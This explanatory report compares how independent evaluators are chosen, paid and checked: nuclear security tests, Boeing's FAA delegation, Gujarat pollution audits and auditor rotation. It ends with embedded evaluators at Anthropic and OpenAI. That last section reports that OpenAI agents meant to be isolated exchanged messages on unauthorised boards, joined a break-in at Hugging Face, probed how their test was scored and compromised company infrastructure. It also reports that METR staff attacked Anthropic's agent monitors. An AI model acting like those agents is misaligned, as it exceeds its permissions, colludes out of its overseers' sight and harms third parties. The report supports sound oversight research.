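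GAO was more critical of how the NRC decided which attacks a plant must be able to repel. The NRC's threat analysts asked the industry for comments while they were still assessing the intelligence. They then dropped certain weapons after the industry objected to them, partly on grounds of cost. The commissioners later removed two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. NRC officials said the analysts' changes came from further analysis, and it is reasonable to ask how much a private guard force can be expected to withstand. But even the most independent red team will make a plant look safer than it is if the rules forbid the team to use a likely weapon. GAO recommended that a different office deal with the industry, so that the analysts could work undisturbed.

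The NRC revised its procedures for safety checks and began to send out the attackers' schedule three months at a time instead of six. It also began testing every plant once every three years instead of every eight. In August 2005 Congress required the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence an exercise, but let it decide what was necessary. That requirement is now in the *Security evaluations* section of the U.S. Code. By 2008, according to the NRC, active-duty members of the US special operations forces were helping to design the scenarios and independently assessing the mock attackers. This addressed the worry that Wackenhut's attackers might hold back, since special forces soldiers can recognise a half-hearted assault. Wackenhut kept the contract for years, and a 2012 copy of the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* still named it as the attackers'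 manager.

### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets safety rules. The FAA makes some of the decisions itself and delegates the rest to a unit inside the company. For example, after Boeing's engineers test a component, a Boeing employee in this unit may check the evidence for the FAA and approve it or send it back. Other members of the unit inspect finished aircraft and, when the FAA allows it, issue the certificate that each aircraft needs to fly.

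Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The current system dates from a 2005 rule, and Boeing joined it in 2009. While members of the unit act for the FAA, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of the company. Boeing must ensure that their other duties don't conflict with this work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt directly with FAA specialists. Now the company selects and manages the members.

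The FAA has strong practical reasons to delegate. In 2019 its acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Boeing's specialists also know its aircraft better than most government engineers could, and FAA engineers who replaced them would still depend on the company for test data.

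The safety record doesn't suggest that delegation is reckless either. Between February 2009 and the end of 2018, accidents on US passenger airlines killed one passenger. Many other things made flying safer in those years, so the record can't be credited to delegation, but it is hard to reconcile with a system that routinely approved dangerous aircraft.

### The 2016 survey and the 737 MAX

In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed the members of its unit about undue pressure. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% believed they had experienced it, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). About 31% of respondents believed they had experienced it more than once. Members blamed heavy workloads, schedules and their "dual role" as both the FAA's representatives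 and Boeing's technical experts. Internal evaluators at AI labs have a similar dual role when they must also show that safety is improving.

DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the House inquiry into the 737 MAX, noted that 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. Employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to, so the 97% figure doesn't contradict the 29%. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers in how to treat these employees, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it.

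The survey covered employees who worked on a range of airliners, BloombergQuint reported, so it doesn't measure pressure on those working on the 737 MAX in particular. Boeing asked whether people had felt pressure, so the 39% includes anyone who felt it but never gave in. The figure may also miss people so used to pressure that they no longer noticed it. Still, about four months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing had evidence that the problem was common. The committee received the survey from a whistleblower, not from Boeing.

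Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee concluded that Boeing withheld this finding from the FAA, as reported in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to alert the agency to possible problems.

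A conflict of interest may explain some of that silence, but the rules were also at fault. After the first crash, the FAA began a review of MCAS. According to the unfinished draft, Boeing's actions during development and what it told the FAA complied with the agency's regulations, so an independent engineer might also have approved the system. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, concluded that the regulations needed repair.

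The FAA opened investigations into possible violations in Boeing's unit in June 2019 and March 2020. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) urged the agency that July to pursue them vigorously. In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging among other things that managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had pressed members of the unit to inspect aircraft that weren't ready. Boeing settled in 2021.

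### Reporting lines, pay and access to the regulator

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's. Supervisors who interfere with a member's work, for instance by threatening or harassing them, face civil penalties. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop members from talking to FAA staff. The researcher who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR had no such right.

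The Act also required the expert panel, which started work in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. They still questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked the company's planes had these doubts too.

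By then Boeing had changed the unit's reporting line, separating its administrators from its design engineers and business divisions in 2021. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson to advise members. The panel found that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. As at Wackenhut, however, the separate lines still answer to the same leaders, who have to sell the company's product. A change in reporting line gives testers valuable day-to-day protection from the manager whose deadline they are holding up, but less protection if the pressure comes from the chief executive.

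Pay was harder to separate, and the panel found that Boeing could still retaliate through members' salaries and furlough ranking, which affects who loses work when the company cuts staff. That October Boeing announced plans to cut about 17,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. In such a year, an inspector known for causing delays can see the risk without a manager threatening anybody. The FAA could approve members' appointments, but it didn't set their pay or decide whom Boeing laid off. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including 44 for Boeing, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

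A right to contact the regulator is useful only if the regulator acts. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned Boeing's leaders in 2018 that exhausted workers and production pressure were endangering safety. He retired that August, wrote to the board twice in early 2019 and got no reply. He and his lawyers then wrote to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only after members of Congress had publicly pressed it. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he described caused either crash, but nobody could have known that when he raised them.

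The NRC's inspectors were in a better position than the FAA because they were present at the mock attacks. When attackers got inside the plant, no employee had to be brave enough to report it. The FAA relies much more on what members of Boeing's unit choose to report, so their pay and fears matter more.

Secrecy matters more when testing guards than when testing aircraft parts, because guards can prepare for an attack they know is coming. Advance notice doesn't make a bolt stronger, so Boeing can schedule most certification tests openly. But the people who assemble aircraft can also prepare for an inspection, so advance notice could still distort the FAA's view of how a factory normally works.

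In September 2025 the FAA proposed penalties of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of breaches of quality rules around the time a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had determined didn't comply with the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. All of this happened after the 2020 law, the new reporting line and the ombudsperson. But the FAA did learn of the pressure, which may mean that the newer protections made it easier to report.

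The fine was equivalent to about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The FAA has more influence over Boeing through its control of deliveries than through fines. After the accident in January 2024, it limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. It had already taken back the power to issue the final certificates for individual aircraft, in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing can't get these certificates sooner by hurrying its staff if the staff can't issue them.

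The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025. In late September, two weeks after it proposed the fine, it let Boeing's unit resume issuing final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with the FAA's inspectors. This arrangement could show whether Boeing's employees are more lenient than the FAA's inspectors. If they are, they should find fewer faults in their weeks, provided Boeing can't choose which aircraft come up in which week.

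## Auditors in Gujarat and elsewhere: random assignment, re-checks and rotation

The alternating weeks at Boeing were an accidental test of leniency, and economists ran a deliberate one in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked at half of a group of factories, kept the existing arrangements at the other half, and had independent engineers measure the pollution at both. The results show how much evaluators' reports can change when the evaluators no longer depend on the organisation they are evaluating.

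### Gujarat's audit market

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory in the experiment had to hire and pay a certified private firm to do the audit. The auditors had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

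Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Factory owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports. A board official, Hardik Shah, told Harvard Kennedy School (2016) that he and his colleagues doubted some auditors, "but we had no proof".

Low prices were one sign that audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. An auditor who had agreed on the result in advance could charge less than an honest competitor because they didn't need to measure anything.

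### Four changes at once

In the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, 473 factories had to hire a private auditor. The researchers included all of them in the experiment, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and leaving 240 under the old one.

In 2009, its first year, the new system differed from the old one in three ways. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited the factories unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

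In 2010 the researchers also began paying auditors for accuracy, which they measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment was still 45,000 rupees.

In late 2010, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again at factories in both groups.

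### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors found 7% of factories above the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the engineers did, which makes sense if many auditors never took the reading and wrote down a figure unlikely to attract attention. An auditor who only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier.

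Part of the gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because they arranged their visits in advance and a factory could run its filters properly that day. But factories under the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and there the gap was much smaller.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

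Nine audit firms worked under both systems in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system. The new system therefore did more than attract more honest firms.

### Pollution and cost

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. One measure of pollution was biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much oxygen a factory's waste would use up in a river. For factories whose waste water received no further treatment, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average reading of 191 and a legal limit of 30.

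J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollution combined. But the improvement came mainly from water, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11.

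The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Better information reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a factory above the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

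The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory, including the extra auditing, the re-checks and new pollution equipment. They put the benefits at $7,300, but warned that these figures were far from definitive.

### Separating the parts

The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, so they tested the changes as a package. The 80% reduction in false reports is therefore the effect of the whole package. They also found some weaker evidence about the individual changes.

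Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have helped. When this pay began at the start of 2010, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the previous year. But all of these auditors became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the jump.

The re-checks probably mattered too. When the engineers began re-checking factories under the old system, auditors who had just been re-checked reported more accurately, perhaps because they realised that any of their work could be checked. Even if each reading has only a one in five chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none is re-checked.

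Higher pay alone probably would not have been enough to make auditors report accurately. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever factory they visited, yet their reports differed between the two systems. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the money, or passed some of it to the client, and still invented the readings.

The experiment doesn't show the separate effects of random assignment and payment from a pool. The argument for combining them is that each addresses a problem the other doesn't. If factories can still choose their auditor, a fixed fee doesn't stop them from choosing a lenient one. If they can't choose but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements. Even with both in place, a factory could offer a bribe, but re-checks make bribes more expensive because the auditor has more to lose.

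### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and factories have paid a fixed fee.

Gujarat had not adopted the re-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the experiment. Officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not hired outside experts to repeat measurements on site. A former official said that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thinks that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain this. Gujarat therefore stopped factories from choosing their auditors but did not introduce re-checks, the part most likely to expose a false reading. Its auditors may be more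 honest than before, but we can't assume that false reports fell by 80% across the state.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the site's owner) among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. In March 2026 the ministry appointed the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme for five years. Its role includes monitoring the auditors' performance, according to The Week's *National Productivity Council to act as designated agency for environment audit* (2026). On May 26 the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

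### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Gujarat's old system already included rotation. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Falsification might have been more common without the limit, but a factory that had to change auditors could hire another lenient one, and the new auditor would also want to keep the client for the next three years.

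The case for rotation is that people who work together for years become friendly, and that an evaluator gets used to faults a newcomer would notice. The case against it is that a newcomer doesn't know where to look. Some invented figures show how these effects can combine. Suppose an auditor notices 60% of a client's errors in the first year and reports 95% of those, so 57% of all errors are reported. By the third year the auditor notices 80% and reports 85% of those, which raises the total to 68%. By the seventh year the auditor notices 85% but, out of friendship with the client, reports only 60% of those, and the total falls to 51%. With these numbers, it would be a mistake either to replace the auditor every year or never to replace them.

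Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at nearly 6,000 factories that supply large brands. Teams reported fewer violations when they had inspected the same supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the inspection instead of the buyer, as the evidence on credit ratings would suggest.

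A second visit may find fewer violations because the factory has fixed them. A fair test therefore compares a returning team with a new team at the same stage in a factory's history. The study also points to a possible drawback of rotation, since less experienced and less trained teams found fewer violations. Sending a different expert is likely to help more than sending a beginner.

### Rotating partners and rotating firms

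In financial auditing, rotation can mean replacing the partner in charge of a client's audit or replacing the whole firm. Replacing only the partner loses less knowledge, because the new partner has the firm's files and can ask colleagues about the client. But the firm still wants to keep the client.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied China, where audit partners must hand over a client after a fixed period. They had data on the corrections that auditors had made to companies' draft accounts. Most research has to infer audit quality from the published accounts, which show only the end result.

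According to ACCA (2018), the accountants' professional body, auditors made corrections in 77% of cases in a partner's final year before mandatory rotation and 75% in the successor's first year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Corrections that lowered profits were nearly twice as common as those that raised them, and reduced reported profits by 16.2% on average.

The rise in the first year fits the idea that a new partner notices errors the previous one missed. The rise in the final year shows that rotation can work even before a partner is replaced, because the departing partner knows that a successor will soon look through the files. If partners changed every five years and these rates held, auditors would correct about 70% of accounts over each cycle, a modest gain over the 66% without rotation. This comparison assumes that drafts contain about as many errors every year,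 since more corrections could otherwise mean worse drafts.

Chi, Huang, Liao and Xie (2009), however, found no consistent evidence that mandatory partner rotation improved audits in Taiwan. Zhang has suggested that rotation matters especially in China because personal relationships are so important in business there. If so, the benefit may not carry over to other countries.

The successor also has to be independent of the predecessor. CUHK Business School notes that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China raise doubts about how well rotation works. Partners there can return to a client after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that those who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably. A partner who expects to come back has a reason to stay on good terms with the client.

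Replacing the whole firm removes the loyalty between colleagues, but studies of this stronger remedy have mostly had disappointing results. From 2006 to 2010, South Korea required listed companies to change audit firms after six years. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found no significant change in audit quality after the forced changes, while fees rose. In Spain, Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) found no sign that a nine-year limit had made auditors more willing to warn that a company might fail. The Spanish test was weak because the government repealed the rule before the first nine years were up.

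Italy has required rotation for much longer. Audit firms there served three-year terms and could renew them only twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors were more cautious in their third and last term. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that the quality of accounts was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years. Both results could mean that auditors improve as they learn about a client. The first could also mean that auditors become stricter once the client can no longer reappoint them, and the two explanations are hard to separate in the Italian data.

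The United States chose the milder form. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires audit firms to change a client's lead partner every five years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms as well, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt this. In a 2003 study that the Act required, most of the largest audit firms told the GAO that changing firms would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but a new auditor does need time to learn a company's books.

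### Auditing as a step into management

Companies also have internal auditors, employees who check their own employer's accounts and controls. An AI lab's internal evaluators are in a position more like theirs than like an outside accountant's. Most Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into management jobs after a time, according to a survey cited in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015).

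This kind of rotation brings in new people, but it also means an auditor may soon work for a manager whose department they are now examining. Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of board audit committees, then compared companies' financial records. Companies that rotated internal auditors this way had lower-quality financial reporting than those that didn't.

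The companies chose their own staffing, so they may have differed in other ways. The result also can't show whether auditors were lenient with future bosses or left before they had learned the job. Either problem could arise in an AI company that treats safety testing as a step toward a job building models.

Christ and colleagues found less harm at companies where the leaders or supervisors of internal audit stayed in place, or where the board's audit committee or management kept a close watch. Experienced leaders can preserve knowledge while junior staff come and go. They are also less likely to be looking for their next job in the department under review.

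Kempf found that the chance of a job at an investment bank rewarded credit analysts for accuracy. A bank could compare an analyst's ratings with later downgrades. The career incentive here is different. Much of what an internal auditor finds never becomes public, so a future boss inside the company may remember how pleasant the auditor was to work with more clearly than how accurate they were.

### Where each remedy worked

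Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where the law required audits and there were enough auditors to do them. In both years of the experiment, more audit firms volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh looked into copying the scheme but had no such pool of auditors, and in 2019 their factories were still certifying their own compliance. Random assignment also doesn't ensure that audits are filed. Roughly three in ten factories filed none in each year of the experiment, under either system.

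Paying auditors from a common pool works only if the fee covers the real cost of the work and someone other than the factory controls the money. Proposals to fund AI evaluators this way depend on the same conditions.

Re-checks worked because the engineers could repeat a measurement soon afterwards and had nothing to gain from the result. Their colleges audited only a more heavily polluting class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors. The researchers also averaged each auditor's results over several pollutants, because pollution varies from day to day and a single mismatch is weak evidence. A lab could similarly have someone rerun an automated test. A judgement about whether a model could replace a researcher would be harder to re-check, because two honest evaluators might disagree. The researchers warned that over a longer period the re-checkers might start to collude with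 the auditors.

Rotation helped most clearly in China, around a handover that both partners knew was coming. A fixed date also matters because managers who can move an evaluator whenever they like can use rotation to punish an unwelcome finding. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* describes research suggesting that partners who report serious weaknesses in a client's controls may suffer for it, and recommends that audit firms check whether reassignments discourage such reports. At Moody's, changes of analyst tended to follow downgrades, which raises the same worry.

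Evaluators who rotate in must also be able to do the job. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* reports that internal auditors improved the monitoring of a company's accounts only when they were both competent and independent. A company that replaces its best evaluators with novices may gain nothing from the novices' independence.

An evaluator's next job can also create a conflict of interest. A head of internal audit who comes from the finance department and expects to return there has the chief financial officer as a past and future boss. According to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*, the Institute of Internal Auditors has recommended that the board's audit committee help choose and assess anyone in that position, and look especially closely at how thoroughly that person audits their old department.

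## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies still choose their outside evaluators, while factories in Gujarat no longer choose their auditors. But the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can now see more than they used to. For years they mostly tested models remotely, and some had only days to do it. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked at Anthropic with nearly the same access as its own employees. They can check things that a remote tester never sees, but they may have to leave much of what they learn out of their published reports.

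### From remote tests to a desk in the office

Outside evaluators have usually tested models through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. This works well for measuring what a finished model can do, but reveals little about how a company uses its own models, which now write code, run experiments and help to train other models. Whether the company would notice one of these models misbehaving depends on its permissions, logs and staff, which evaluators can't see through an API.

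*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that evaluators can assess such risks much better from inside the company, where they can test live systems, question the people who run them, read internal records and compare the results. For example, evaluators might read that monitoring covers all of a company's AI agents but hear from an engineer about an exception.

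METR first tried putting an evaluator inside a lab in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR thought would be hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. On October 22, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. METR still tests models before release, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

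### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had already spent six days working inside OpenAI that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how their test was scored rather than to steal the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes in detail how the investigators worked and what they could not do.

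They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29. Six were close to questions METR had published the day before as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame away from the models.

Under the agreed scope, the investigators also did not assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI ended the period under review on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But OpenAI itself reported that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after July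 13. The investigators could therefore say a lot about what the agents had done but much less about how OpenAI had managed them.

OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators only two days. It gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, and they checked a random sample of the agents' messages to see how much was still missing. They substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. For instance, they first thought a name in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent. Two days with the original selection would have produced a less reliable report, even though nobody had tried to mislead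 them.

The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure instead of searching it themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents.

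Three people also could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR considers less reliable than human researchers. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and 122 of the transcripts came from other copies of Sol that had used the message board. METR does not report any sign that Sol protected other copies of itself. Using another developer's model would remove doubt about whether it did, but OpenAI would probably not want to send its transcripts to a competitor.

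### The September commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to government supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI.

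Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 and METR's new access on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received company equipment and workspace.

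Amodei's comparison with banking is only partly right. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a US regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. These people work for the government, and neither a bank nor a plant can remove them. Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

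### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. This creates a risk of favourable results even if neither company looks for a lenient evaluator, because managers prefer to invite back people who were easy to work with. A company that can also choose when the evaluation happens may schedule it for a time when it expects good results.

METR does not take payment from companies for its independent assessments, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 during the Hugging Face investigation. It relies on outside funding, and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore lose a lab's goodwill without losing its main funding, but it needs the lab's permission to do embedded work. Outside funding can also create an incentive, since an organisation that raises money to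 study dangerous AI has some reason to find danger.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in those six months. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

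Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help large firms use the model, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, its colleagues at Accenture might find Claude projects harder to sell. Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, but both deals give it an interest in customers trusting AI models.

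The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for independence. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. A business group with 30,000 trained staff is almost certainly a significant commercial tie.

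Anthropic's criteria also rule out evaluators who depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's money may hardly matter to the firm as a whole, but it could matter a great deal to the unit doing the evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

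### Who may publish and who may redact

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the results, though EconoTimes reports that it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

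Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says. A right to redact can be much narrower, covering only a password or the design of a new chip, for example. It can also be so broad that the difference almost disappears. The terms of METR's work have varied:

| Assessment | The company's power | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's staff survey, May 2026 | Veto the whole review or redact sensitive information | That Anthropic had made redactions |
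| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | The main terms, and whether important information was missing that METR could not describe |
| Review of automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |

Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, and so are most conclusions drawn from it. The August terms allowed OpenAI to remove some of METR's conclusions, in which case METR could have told readers only that something important was missing. OpenAI did not remove any conclusions, but it allowed only 30 quotations in the public version to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that,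 except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

After Anthropic's much heavier redactions in November, readers have to trust METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement if METR is more disinterested, but other experts still can't check its reasoning. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She also thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make standardised, testable claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

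Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

They also mention a less helpful option, an exit clause that lets a company withdraw before publication. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it works much like a veto. Suppose evaluators complete 20 assessments and find serious problems in six. If the companies withdraw from four of those six, the public sees 16 reports, only two of which describe serious problems. The apparent rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, although every published report is accurate. Drug companies produced the same distortion when they left failed antidepressant trials unpublished.

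### Trade secrets and work for a rival

The companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who works inside a lab may overhear how it trains a model or see projects outside the scope of the assessment, and a competitor could use that knowledge. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

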